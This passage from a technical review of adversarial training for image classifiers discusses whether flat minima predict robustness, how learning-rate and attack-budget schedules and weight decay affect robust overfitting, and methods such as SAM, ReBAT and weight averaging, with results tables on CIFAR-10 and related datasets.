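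| SiLU units | 40.0% | 46.3% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Entropy-SGD | 41.4% | 43.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Label noise | 43.8% | 44.5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| AWP | 45.7% | 46.4% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| AutoAugment (automated data augmentation) | 46.0% | 46.5% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

At the end of training, the flatter networks are mostly more robust, but much of the spread in their robustness comes from robust overfitting. With early stopping, plain adversarial training is only one point behind AWP, and it beats Entropy-SGD, which ended up flattest by the average-case measure. Within a single run, sharpness began to rise just as robust overfitting set in, so flatness seems more useful for detecting overfitting than for ranking methods by their best checkpoints.

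The 0.85 correlation is also with adversarial loss, not robust accuracy. A network that guesses at random among ten classes has a loss of 2.3. The overfitted networks reached about 4 on attacked test images because they were confident in wrong answers. Above 2.3, reducing the loss mostly makes wrong answers less confident without correcting them. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be less sure of every label, almost halved average-case sharpness but raised final robust accuracy by only 1.6 points.

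In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues ran a larger test of whether sharpness predicts the robust generalisation gap. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight settings that included the architecture, the training method, the batch size and the use of AWP. Their statistic, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of networks. It is 1 if the sharper network in every pair has the larger gap, and −1 if the sharper network always has the smaller gap. The right-hand column averages τ over groups of networks with similar losses on adversarial training examples.

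| Measured on training images | τ, all networks | τ, similar training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case sharpness | −0.36 | −0.12 |
| Rise in loss under a worst-case weight shift | −0.22 | 0.05 |
| The same, scale-invariant | −0.25 | 0.01 |
| Length of the input gradient on clean images | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| Adversarial training loss | −0.78 | −0.12 |

Across all the networks, sharper networks had somewhat smaller gaps, the opposite of what the flatness hypothesis predicts. Among networks that fit their training data equally well, sharpness was almost unrelated to the gap. The adversarial training loss was by far the best predictor. Networks that fit their adversarial training examples more closely had wider gaps.

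The two studies are compatible, because a network can have a small gap and still have low robustness. The larger study includes networks trained without any attack, which have almost no robustness on training or test images and therefore almost no gap. Kim and colleagues also found that average-case sharpness predicts robust accuracy better than it predicts the gap, which agrees with the earlier result. But their values were still negative on average when they compared only networks trained by the same method, so the mix of methods isn't the whole explanation. They measured robustness with PGD-10, a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

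### SAM without adversarial examples

A correlation can't show whether flatness causes robustness. A better test is to train a network for flatness alone and then attack it. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, did this with PreAct ResNet-18 networks trained on clean images using SAM, which updates the weights using the gradient at a shifted point. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10.

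| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 1/255 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | ℓ2, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% | 51.7% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6% | 45.1% | 9.4% | 56.3% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 16/255 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 61.7% | 84.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 1/255 | 93.7% | 86.4% | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 84.2% | 81.5% | 78.4% | 80.8% |

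SAM clearly helps against the smallest attacks, and a larger weight shift ρ helps more. But most of the benefit is gone by 2/255, a quarter of the usual attack budget of 8/255. Neither this paper nor its longer successor includes attacks of 8/255 on image classifiers in its main results. The best SAM network kept only 15.6% accuracy at 2/255, so its accuracy at 8/255 would probably be close to zero.

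The successor, *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), used AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, so weak gradient attacks are unlikely to explain the gains. On CIFAR-10, SAM raised robust accuracy from 31.7% to 51.8%, compared with 84.8% for adversarial training under an ℓ2 budget. On CIFAR-100, the paper's opening comparison shows a rise from 3.4% to 25.4%, but the lower figure is for a network trained with Adam. Ordinary SGD reached 11.4%, so SAM's gain over SGD is 14 points.

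An ℓ2 budget of 32/255 is also very small. It allows a change of length 0.125, whereas moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74, about 14 times as long.

Both papers suggest SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters most. SAM does take much less computation, but the clean-accuracy argument for it is weaker, because how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses depends on the budget. In the table, adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 16/255 loses only 0.1 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training, and it keeps 61.7% accuracy under the same attack that leaves the best SAM network with 15.6%.

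### Are weight shifts and input shifts equivalent?

Zhang and colleagues explain SAM's effect by what they call a duality. In a linear layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, a change δ to the input and a change V to the weights have similar effects:

W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ

(W + V)x = Wx + Vx

A network that tolerates the extra term Vx may therefore also tolerate Wδ. For example, a layer with weights (2, 1) and input (1, 2) outputs 4. Reducing both input values by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.3, and so does changing the weights by (−0.06, −0.12) instead.

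The match holds only for that input. For the input (2, −1), the same weight change leaves the output unchanged, but reducing both input values by 0.1 still lowers it by 0.3. Because SAM uses one weight shift for a whole batch, a network that withstands that shift may still be vulnerable to attacks that change each image separately.

They support the argument with a toy model in which one strong feature agrees with the label with probability p, and n weak features each lean slightly towards it, by an amount η. An attacker can reverse the weak features but not the strong one, so a robust classifier should rely more on the strong feature. If the weight on each weak feature is 1, ordinary training gives the strong feature the weight

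w* = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2η)

Adversarial training with budget ε multiplies w* by η/(η − ε), which doubles it when ε is half of η. Wei and colleagues state that SAM with a weight shift of size ρ multiplies w* by about 1 + 2ρ²/3, an increase of 0.7% when ρ = 0.1. This is too high, because their proof replaces a factor exp(−w²/2n) with exp(−w²). Restoring the original factor reduces the increase to ρ²/(3n), or 0.003% with 100 weak features. So SAM moves this model in the right direction, but much too little to explain the gains in real networks.

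### Flat because confident

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, ask what flatness in the weights implies for changes to the input. They split a network into its last layer, with weights w, and everything before it, which turns an image into a list of features z. Their measure of flatness, relative sharpness, has a simple formula for one image:

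κ = ‖w‖² · ‖z‖² · Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The last two factors are the trace that Wang and colleagues penalise in the top layer. Multiplying by ‖w‖² makes the measure scale-invariant, since multiplying the features by 10 and dividing the weights by 10 leaves κ unchanged.

The sum depends only on how confident the network is. With two classes, it falls from 0.5 at 50% confidence to 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02, at 99%. The true label doesn't appear in the formula, so the value is the same whether the network is right or wrong.

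| Probability of the correct class | Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) | Cross-entropy | Slope of the cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

The slope is how fast the loss rises as the wrong class's score increases relative to the correct class's. A successful attack moves an image down the table. Curvature is greatest in the middle row, at the decision boundary, and falls as the network becomes confident in the wrong class.

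Walter and colleagues observed this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. During a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, relative sharpness peaked within the first few steps and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising. The attack had moved the images into large, flat regions where the network gave wrong labels with high confidence, which the paper calls the "Uncanny Valley". The same happened with three other architectures and with networks trained on CIFAR-100. Although the curvature vanishes in these regions, the loss for the correct label still has a steep slope there, as the last row of the table shows.

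Another experiment made the network flatter without retraining it, by multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant s between 0.25 and 50. A larger s increases ‖w‖², but for an image the network already classifies with high confidence, it reduces the confidence term much faster. With s = 50, the loss stayed almost constant along part of a weak attack's path and then rose sharply. Images with lower relative sharpness at the start had wider flat regions around them.

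However, multiplying all the class scores by the same positive number never changes which score is highest. Every adversarial example for the original network therefore also fools the scaled one, so the extra flatness provides no protection against misclassification. Making the class scores very large can even cause gradient masking.

### Why flatness protects only nearby inputs

The theory behind these experiments turns a change in the image into a change in the last layer. If the features change by at most L times as much as the image, then moving the image a distance δ moves the features by at most Lδ. A shift in the last layer's weights can reproduce any such change, as in the duality argument. Walter and colleagues then expand the loss in powers of this shift and obtain the bound

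rise in loss ≤ (L²/2r²) · κ · δ² + C · δ³

where r is the smallest length the features can have and C depends on L, r, and the numbers of classes and features. Reducing κ shrinks the first term and so increases the distance over which the loss is guaranteed to stay low. But the δ³ term remains even if κ is zero, so the guaranteed distance has an upper limit. Flatness at one point gives no control over how the loss curves farther away.

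Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that this bound is wrong as stated because it omits the gradient of the loss. The derivation assumes that the gradient is zero at a minimum, but training minimises the average loss, and at its minimum the gradients of individual examples can cancel out without being zero.

Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, 1. Two have label 1 and the third has label 0. The model does best by giving label 1 a probability of 2/3, which leaves all three examples with a non-zero gradient. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.00232, more than 210 times what the bound allows.

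The omitted term is large in trained networks too. Opazo took five CIFAR-10 ResNets and moved the features of 2,048 test images along the gradient by 0.1% of their length. For the typical image, the slope contributed more than ten times as much to the rise in loss as the quadratic term in the bound. Opazo's corrected version is

rise in loss ≤ g · d + (D²/8) · d²

where d is the distance that the features move, g is the length of the loss gradient with respect to them, and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. This is close to the formula for the safe distance around an image, in which slope and curvature both matter. The corrected bound still guarantees only a limited distance, so the main conclusion about local protection survives. But low relative sharpness alone doesn't guarantee even that.

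### Is flatness the cause?

Opazo also found a problem with using relative sharpness as part of a training objective. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the scores equally, so the predicted probabilities stay the same, but the measure changes because it contains ‖w‖². For example, with one feature and two classes whose weights are 1 and −1, ‖w‖² is 2. Adding 10 to both weights makes them 11 and 9, which raises ‖w‖² to 202.

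Opazo shifted the weights of networks in a way that left their predictions unchanged but made their relative sharpness 100 times higher. After one update on an objective that included relative sharpness, the original and shifted networks made different predictions. For each of five CIFAR-10 ResNets, the largest difference in a predicted probability was at least 0.99. Subtracting the average class vector from the weights before computing relative sharpness eliminated the difference.

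The factor of 100 is deliberately extreme. In the same five networks with ordinary training, the measure was initially only 10 to 12% too high, and weight decay reduced the excess. AWP's limit also grows with the length of each layer's weights, so in principle it has the same flaw, but the effect is probably small. Still, the experiment shows that training on a flatness measure can change a network's behaviour for reasons other than flatness.

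SAM's gains may not come from flatness either. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compares several kinds of image classifier trained with and without SAM, weight decay and data augmentation, starting each comparison from the same initial weights. The networks trained with these methods often ended at sharper minima, even by measures designed to ignore rescaling, but were more accurate and handled common image corruptions such as noise and compression better. These corruptions are not adversarial attacks, so the result is relevant to SAM's benefits in general but doesn't directly test its robustness to PGD.

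In a simpler test, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points and then moved the rings closer together. Every network still classified all the test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. Sharpness can therefore reflect a difficult boundary in the data rather than a failure to generalise. The confidence term may also explain why the regularised image classifiers looked sharp. Data augmentation and weight decay stop a network from fitting its training images completely, which leaves it less confident and so raises relative sharpness.

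The claim that a flat minimum makes a network robust therefore doesn't hold in general. Within one adversarial training run, however, rising sharpness is a useful sign of robust overfitting, provided that the sharpness measure uses newly generated attacks and accounts for the scale of the weights. The case for AWP rests on its results under AutoAttack, which are valid whether or not flatness explains them.

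## How should the learning rate and the attack strength change during training?

Every adversarial training run already has a learning rate and an attack budget, so changing them over time adds almost no computation. The usual schedule keeps the learning rate high for most of the run and then cuts it tenfold. Robust accuracy jumps after the cut, but robust overfitting soon follows, so the standard remedy is to stop training near the peak. Later methods prevent most of the overfitting but raise peak robust accuracy by only a few percentage points. Starting with a weak attack helps mainly when training would otherwise stall.

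### Stepwise, cosine and cyclic schedules

Let t be the current epoch, T the total number of epochs and η₀ the starting rate. A stepwise schedule divides the learning rate by a fixed factor d at chosen epochs, so after k cuts it is

η(t) = η₀ / dᵏ

A cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually to zero:

η(t) = (η₀/2) · (1 + cos(πt/T))

A cyclic schedule raises the rate from zero to a maximum η_max and then brings it back down. If the maximum comes two fifths of the way through the run,

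η(t) = η_max · t/(0.4T) for t up to 0.4T

η(t) = η_max · (T − t)/(0.6T) after that

A run in which the learning rate rises and falls once is also called one-cycle training. The table shows the three schedules with common settings for a 200-epoch run. The stepwise schedule cuts the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150.

| Epoch | Stepwise, from 0.1 | Cosine, from 0.1 | Cyclic, maximum 0.2 |
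|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.2 |
| 120 | 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.133 |
| 160 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.067 |

The survey by Zhao and colleagues also lists exponential decay, which shrinks the rate by the same proportion every epoch. Most of the early literature used stepwise schedules. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings of 21 published methods, 18 of which used a stepwise schedule. Those 18 varied widely in other settings, with starting rates from 0.01 to 0.3 and runs of 64 to 300 epochs.

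Rice and colleagues compared the three schedules on CIFAR-10, along with two gentler ones. One lowered the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs for 500 epochs, and the other lowered it linearly from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150. Robust overfitting occurred under all five. The smoother schedules only made the rise and fall in robust accuracy more gradual, and none reached as high a peak as the stepwise schedule. The cyclic schedule peaked near the end of training, but stretching it to 300 epochs gave worse results at the peak and at the end.

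They then varied the size of the first cut, which came at epoch 100. The table gives the highest accuracy under PGD-10 that any checkpoint reached on the test images.

| Rate after the cut | Size of the cut | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2-fold | 50.7% |
| 0.03 | 3.3-fold | 52.2% |
| 0.01 | 10-fold | 53.3% |
| 0.008 | 12.5-fold | 53.9% |
| 0.006 | 16.7-fold | 54.0% |

Cutting the learning rate more deeply gives a higher peak. Cutting it earlier gave slightly lower peaks, between 52.6% and 53.1%, and raising the starting rate to 0.5 reduced the peak to 49.0%.

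### Early stopping

Since robust accuracy peaks soon after the first learning rate cut, Rice and colleagues recommended stopping there. To find the right epoch without using the test images, they held out 1,000 training images and measured robust accuracy on them during training. The checkpoint that did best on these images had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint on the test set itself. Stopping early had only a small effect on clean accuracy, which for a wide ResNet was 86.1% at the peak in robust accuracy and 86.6% at the end of training.

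Many of the gains in earlier papers disappear when the baseline uses early stopping, so a new method has to beat an early-stopped baseline. TRADES had seemed clearly better than plain PGD training, with 56.6% robust accuracy, but its published code stopped training one epoch after cutting the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues trained it for longer, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack as in the TRADES paper.

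### Weight decay matters as much as the schedule

Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update:

θ ← (1 − ηλ) · θ − η · ∇L(θ)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a coefficient λ of 5 × 10⁻⁴, weight decay shrinks the weights by 0.005% per update. Previous work on adversarial training had used three different values of λ with little discussion. Pang and colleagues trained the same wide ResNet with each value, using early stopping.

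| Weight decay λ | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

Clean accuracy barely changes, so someone tuning λ on clean images would miss an effect of almost six points under AutoAttack. This effect is larger than any gain from AWP in its original tests. Raising λ from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ also improved TRADES from 51.5% to 53.8%.

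The learning rate has to suit the batch size as well. With 512 images per batch and a rate of 0.1, the wide ResNet reached 50.2% accuracy under PGD-10. Raising the rate to 0.4, in proportion to the batch size, increased this to 55.5%. Increasing the rate gradually from zero over the first 10 to 20 epochs changed accuracy under AutoAttack by less than half a point. Replacing SGD with the adaptive optimisers Adam or AdamW lowered AutoAttack accuracy by four to seven points, but Pang and colleagues tried only one learning rate for each.

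### SimpleAT

Liu (2023), in *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, asked whether a better schedule could make early stopping unnecessary. The resulting recipe, SimpleAT, combines one-cycle training with a different loss and with random erasing, which blanks out part of each training image. If sⱼ is the network's score for class j and y is the correct class, the loss is

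k · (s_y − M)² + Σ sⱼ² over all j ≠ y

where k and M are constants. Cross-entropy always falls when the correct class's score rises, so it keeps pushing a network towards greater confidence. This loss has a target, M, and penalises scores above it.

The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack after the last epoch, with no early stopping.

| Training | AutoAttack, end |
|---|---|
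| Cross-entropy, stepwise | 41.1% |
| Cross-entropy, one-cycle | 45.2% |
| Rescaled square loss, stepwise | 42.0% |
| Rescaled square loss, one-cycle | 48.6% |
| The same with random erasing | 50.6% |
| The same with stronger augmentation | 51.5% |
| The same with weight averaging | 52.3% |

One-cycle training alone raises the final accuracy by four points, still below the 47.9% of stepwise training with early stopping. The square loss alone doesn't help much either, though its stepwise run had to start at a rate of 0.001 because gradients exploded at 0.1, so that row doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule. One-cycle training and the square loss together slightly beat early stopping, and the network performs best in the last epoch. Liu's results agree with the earlier finding that no schedule prevents robust overfitting by itself. The schedule has to be combined with something that stops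 the network from fitting its training examples too confidently.

### Training as a game

Lowering the learning rate helps ordinary training but causes overfitting in adversarial training. To explain this, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, describe the min-max problem as a game between an attacker, PGD, and a trainer, SGD. At a constant learning rate of 0.1, the game settles into a balance in which robust accuracy stays roughly steady on both training and test images. Cutting the rate at any point raises training accuracy, but test accuracy soon starts to fall.

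Their explanation relies on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that an attacker can reverse within the budget. Suppose the attack adds faint cat-like patterns to a training photograph of a dog. At a high learning rate, the network often calls the result a cat, because it can't fit such fine details. A lower rate allows it to draw a more complicated decision boundary around individual examples, so it learns to call this image a dog, but it also learns to treat the cat-like patterns as evidence for a dog. An attacker can then fool it on a test photograph of a cat just by strengthening patterns that cats already have.

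Wang and colleagues tested several consequences of this idea:

- They collected adversarial examples that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and showed them to it again after epoch 150. Without a cut in the learning rate, it classified fewer than 25% of them correctly. With a cut, it got most of them right.
- They added non-robust features to the clean images before adversarial training. Stronger features reduced test robustness much more when the learning rate was cut than when it stayed constant.
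- If the network often mistook attacked dogs for cats in training before the cut, it should increasingly mistake attacked cats for dogs in testing afterwards. This correlation between pairs of classes grew steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero without one.
- After the cut, successful attacks on test images contained fewer and fewer features of the wrong class, as expected if the attacker can use features of the right one.

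The reversed confusion between pairs of classes is the most convincing of these, because a general loss of accuracy wouldn't obviously produce it.

In this game, overfitting should depend on the strength of each side. Wang and colleagues kept the attack at PGD-10 with a budget of 8/255 and divided the learning rate at epoch 100 by factors from 1 (no cut) to 20. Robust overfitting worsened steadily as the cut deepened. Together with the results of Rice and colleagues, this means a deep cut raises peak robust accuracy but also worsens the later decline.

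They then fixed the schedule and varied the attack, from no attack to 25 PGD steps with a budget of 20/255. Robust overfitting grew with the budget up to about 10/255 and then shrank, so the usual budget of 8/255 is close to the worst case. The trainer has few non-robust features to memorise under a weak attack, and it can't memorise them under a very strong one, even at a low learning rate.

### Is the cut in the learning rate the cause?

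Robust overfitting can begin without a cut in the learning rate. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Rice and colleagues saw it begin before the first cut, and suggested that their starting rate of 0.01 was already low enough to cause it. A robust ImageNet model also got worse as they continued training it at a constant rate of 0.001. These cases still fit the game account if overfitting depends on the rate being low rather than on the cut itself.

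The weight decay experiments are harder to reconcile with it. The wide ResNets that Pang and colleagues trained with a weight decay λ of 1 × 10⁻⁴ or 2 × 10⁻⁴ began to overfit well before the first learning rate cut at epoch 100, while the rate was still 0.1. One possible reason is batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer and so makes the size of most weights irrelevant to the predictions. Weaker weight decay lets the weights grow, so a step of the same length changes them by a smaller fraction. Weak weight decay might therefore act like a low learning rate. Cutting the rate at epoch 40, just before overfitting began, still left these networks less robust than the one trained with stronger weight decay.

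Cutting the learning rate lets gradient descent settle at sharper minima. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalues during adversarial training. In the last stage, at a learning rate of 0.001, the top eigenvalue was very large and still rising while robust test accuracy fell further. The paper also argues that a network can't reach a very low adversarial training loss without a few large eigenvalues. If so, the sharpness may result from fitting the training examples too closely rather than being a separate cause of overfitting.

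Two other explanations don't involve the learning rate directly. One is label noise. The attack moves an image towards another class, but the image keeps its original label with full certainty. Some labels are then effectively wrong, and memorising them does harm. Wang and colleagues object that memorising bad labels can't explain why ordinary training hardly overfits. Their objection works against mistakes in the dataset, which affect both kinds of training, but not against noise that the attack creates. Learning to label cat-like patterns "dog" looks much like memorising a wrong label, so the two accounts may describe the same process. If label noise is a cause, softening the labels should help. In Pang and colleagues' tests, softening raised a ResNet-18's peak accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.7 points, which is only weak support.

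The other explanation is a shortage of data. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 photographs labelled by an ordinary network, the best checkpoint reached 59.8% robust accuracy, up from 53.3% without them, and the late decline largely disappeared. Adding data was the only remedy they tested that clearly improved on early stopping. Accuracy still varied by almost ten points from epoch to epoch, so choosing a good checkpoint still mattered. The result also fits the game account, since false patterns are harder to memorise when many other images contradict them.

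Rice and colleagues found that doubling the width of a wide ResNet raised its robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% at the peak and from 48.6% to 51.2% at the end of training. Both networks still had a wide gap between peak and end. If the problem were simply that the network is too large for the dataset, the wider network should have ended with a worse result. Most plausibly, the limited data contains false patterns, and a low learning rate lets the network learn them.

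### ReBAT

Wang and colleagues used the game account to design a remedy, rebalanced adversarial training (ReBAT). It changes the trainer in two ways. It makes a smaller cut in the learning rate, and it adds a penalty to the loss:

CE(f(x′), y) + λ · KL(f(x′) ‖ f̄(x′))

Here x′ is the adversarial example, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and f̄ is a copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the weights during training. The penalty keeps the current network's predictions close to those of the averaged network, which change more slowly. After training, the averaged network is the one to use.

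The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack for two architectures, at the checkpoint that did best on held-out images and at the end of 200 epochs.

| Training | ResNet-18, best | ResNet-18, end | Wide ResNet, best | Wide ResNet, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 47.5% | 42.3% | 51.9% | 45.9% |
| PGD-10 with weight averaging | 49.9% | 43.8% | 52.7% | 46.3% |
| AWP | 50.1% | 49.9% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
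| ReBAT | 51.1% | 51.2% | 54.8% | 54.8% |

ReBAT eliminates the late decline and beats early-stopped PGD training by about three points. It also has the highest peak in this comparison on CIFAR-100 (27.6%, versus 24.8% for PGD training). On CIFAR-10, it beats AWP by 1 to 1.5 points.

The smaller cut seems to contradict Rice and colleagues, whose twofold cut gave the lowest peak of the five sizes they tried. Weight averaging explains the difference. With averaging, a network trained with a twofold cut reached a higher peak than one trained with a tenfold cut. The main benefit of a large cut is that it reduces the noise of a high learning rate. Averaging also reduces this noise, and it avoids much of the overfitting. A small cut therefore makes sense only with averaging.

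Wang and colleagues also trained for 500 epochs to see whether robustness would keep improving. They combined ReBAT with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a patch of one training image onto another. The final accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.2% after 200 epochs to 51.3% after 500. With CutMix and weight averaging but no ReBAT, it barely changed (49.6% after 200 epochs and 49.7% after 500). Longer training therefore no longer reduced robustness, and with ReBAT it helped slightly. But ReBAT without CutMix had already reached 51.2% after 200 epochs on the same architecture, so adding CutMix and training for 300 more epochs gained only 0.1 percentage points.

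### Warming up and cycling the budget

The attack can follow a schedule too. To help training get started under a large budget, Liu and colleagues proposed periodic adversarial scheduling, which begins with a small budget and increases it over D epochs. At epoch d, the linear and cosine versions set

ε(d) = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · d/D

ε(d) = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · (1 − cos(πd/D))/2

and then clip the result to lie between 0 and the target budget. Suppose the target is 8/255, with ε_min = 0, ε_max = 16/255 and D = 100. Both versions reach the target at epoch 50 and stay there. At epoch 25, the linear version is at 4/255 and the cosine version at 2.3/255.

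In the periodic form, training has three periods, with the budget and the learning rate restarting at epochs 100 and 150. The program saves the network at the end of each period and combines the predictions of the three saved networks. The table gives accuracy for the constant, cosine and linear budgets, in that order. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under whichever of the study's five attacks lowered it most.

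| Network | Clean | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 98.4%, 98.9%, 98.9% | 80.4%, 83.2%, 83.0% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 71.8%, 74.9%, 76.4% | 41.4%, 41.1%, 41.6% |
| VGG, three periods | 71.7%, 76.1%, 78.1% | 43.4%, 44.2%, 44.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.4%, 81.6%, 81.5% | 42.7%, 43.8%, 44.3% |
| ResNet-18, three periods | 79.0%, 80.1%, 79.7% | 49.0%, 49.5%, 49.3% |

Combining three networks accounts for most of the improvement in the periodic ResNet-18. With a constant budget, the combination is over six points more robust than the single network, and scheduling the budget adds at most half a point. The periodic form needs no extra training time, but each prediction takes three times as much computation. On MNIST, the strongest attack was Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so these networks probably mask their gradients to some extent.

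Scheduling the attack budget makes training less sensitive to the learning rate. Liu and colleagues trained networks on MNIST using Adam with a range of constant learning rates. With a fixed budget of 0.4, only a narrow range of rates worked well. Warming up the budget sped up training at low rates and kept training from diverging at high ones. Warming up the learning rate instead did not give similar benefits.

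Pang and colleagues found much less benefit from warming up the budget. On a ResNet-18, increasing it linearly over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs gave 48.2% to 48.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.5% for a constant budget. They measured each network at its best checkpoint, whereas Liu and colleagues measured the single networks after 200 epochs, when robust overfitting is well advanced. Part of the gain in the table could therefore come from spending fewer epochs at the full budget. Warm-up is most useful when training has trouble getting started, as it does with narrow networks or large budgets but not with a ResNet-18 at 8/255.

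### Choosing harder examples over time

Budget warm-up is a form of curriculum learning, which trains a model on easy examples before hard ones. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) used a range of attack strengths and reported that this improved worst-case accuracy by 25% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on SVHN. Those figures predate AutoAttack and early stopping, so they are weak evidence of how much the method would improve on a modern baseline.

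They measured difficulty by the number of PGD steps. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that extra steps may overshoot and produce a weaker example. It instead measures how close the attack gets to a maximum of the loss, and requires it to get closer as training goes on. The paper proves that training still converges if the attack is imprecise, with a remaining error proportional to the imprecision.

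Both methods require someone to decide in advance when the attack should become harder. Friendly adversarial training, from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), makes this partly automatic by stopping PGD soon after the network misclassifies an image. As the network improves, the attack needs more steps to fool it. The paper reported better results than both curricula and standard PGD training. But when Pang and colleagues tested this kind of stopping on a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to 86.5%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.5% to 46.6%. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell by only 0.9 points, so testing with PGD-10 alone would have missed about half of the drop.

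In *SAT*, Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020) link the curriculum to the shape of the loss. Smaller budgets give a smoother adversarial loss, so a network that starts with easy examples can make progress before the loss becomes rough. Their method, smooth adversarial training, limits the difficulty of each adversarial example and raises the limit during training. One version measures difficulty by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, and the other by the network's predicted probabilities. On CIFAR-100, the best model improved on standard adversarial training by 6 points in clean accuracy and 1 point in robust accuracy. On Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, the gains were 23 and 3 points. As with friendly training, most of the benefit is in clean accuracy. They also report that the curriculum keeps training stable under large budgets, which agrees with the results for budget warm-up.

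More recently, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, question whether hard examples need more attention at all. They measured how much an attack changed the class scores of an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and found that the scores changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. They conclude that training had already made the network too insensitive to changes in the hard images, and that the decision boundary was in the wrong place. However, an image close to the boundary needs only a small change in its scores to be misclassified, so some of this difference would appear anyway. Their method adds a penalty that makes the scores change in proportion to the size of the perturbation.

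All these curricula make the attack weaker than usual for part of the run. Wang and colleagues instead made it stronger than usual after cutting the learning rate, to counter the trainer's greater ability to memorise. They raised the budget from 8/255 to 10/255, 12/255 or 16/255, with proportionally more PGD steps. This reduced robust overfitting, and accuracy under PGD-20 exceeded 57% with weight averaging and a budget of 12/255. At 16/255, robustness suffered because the network could no longer learn enough useful features. Adding a stronger late attack to ReBAT raised a ResNet-18's best AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.4 points and reduced its clean accuracy from 81.9% to 78.7%. On the wide ResNet, the best AutoAttack accuracy stayed at 54.8% and clean accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

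## What does averaging the weights over training achieve?

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network for making predictions, whose weights are an average of those SGD produces during training. ReBAT and the best SimpleAT recipe use it to smooth out the noise of SGD. With ordinary data augmentation, averaging has raised the peak robust accuracy of image classifiers by about one to two and a half points, with little extra computation. But the averaged network still overfits after the learning rate drops, unless something else, such as stronger augmentation or a different loss, limits the overfitting.

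### SWA and EMA

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) gives every saved network the same influence. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, introduced it for ordinary training. They trained a network for, say, three quarters of the usual number of epochs, then continued with a constant or cyclical learning rate that kept SGD moving. With a constant rate, they added the current weights θ to the average θ̄ once per epoch. If θ̄ already contains k networks, the update is

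θ̄ ← (k · θ̄ + θ) / (k + 1)

An exponential moving average (EMA) usually changes after every step of SGD:

θ̄ ← τ · θ̄ + (1 − τ) · θ

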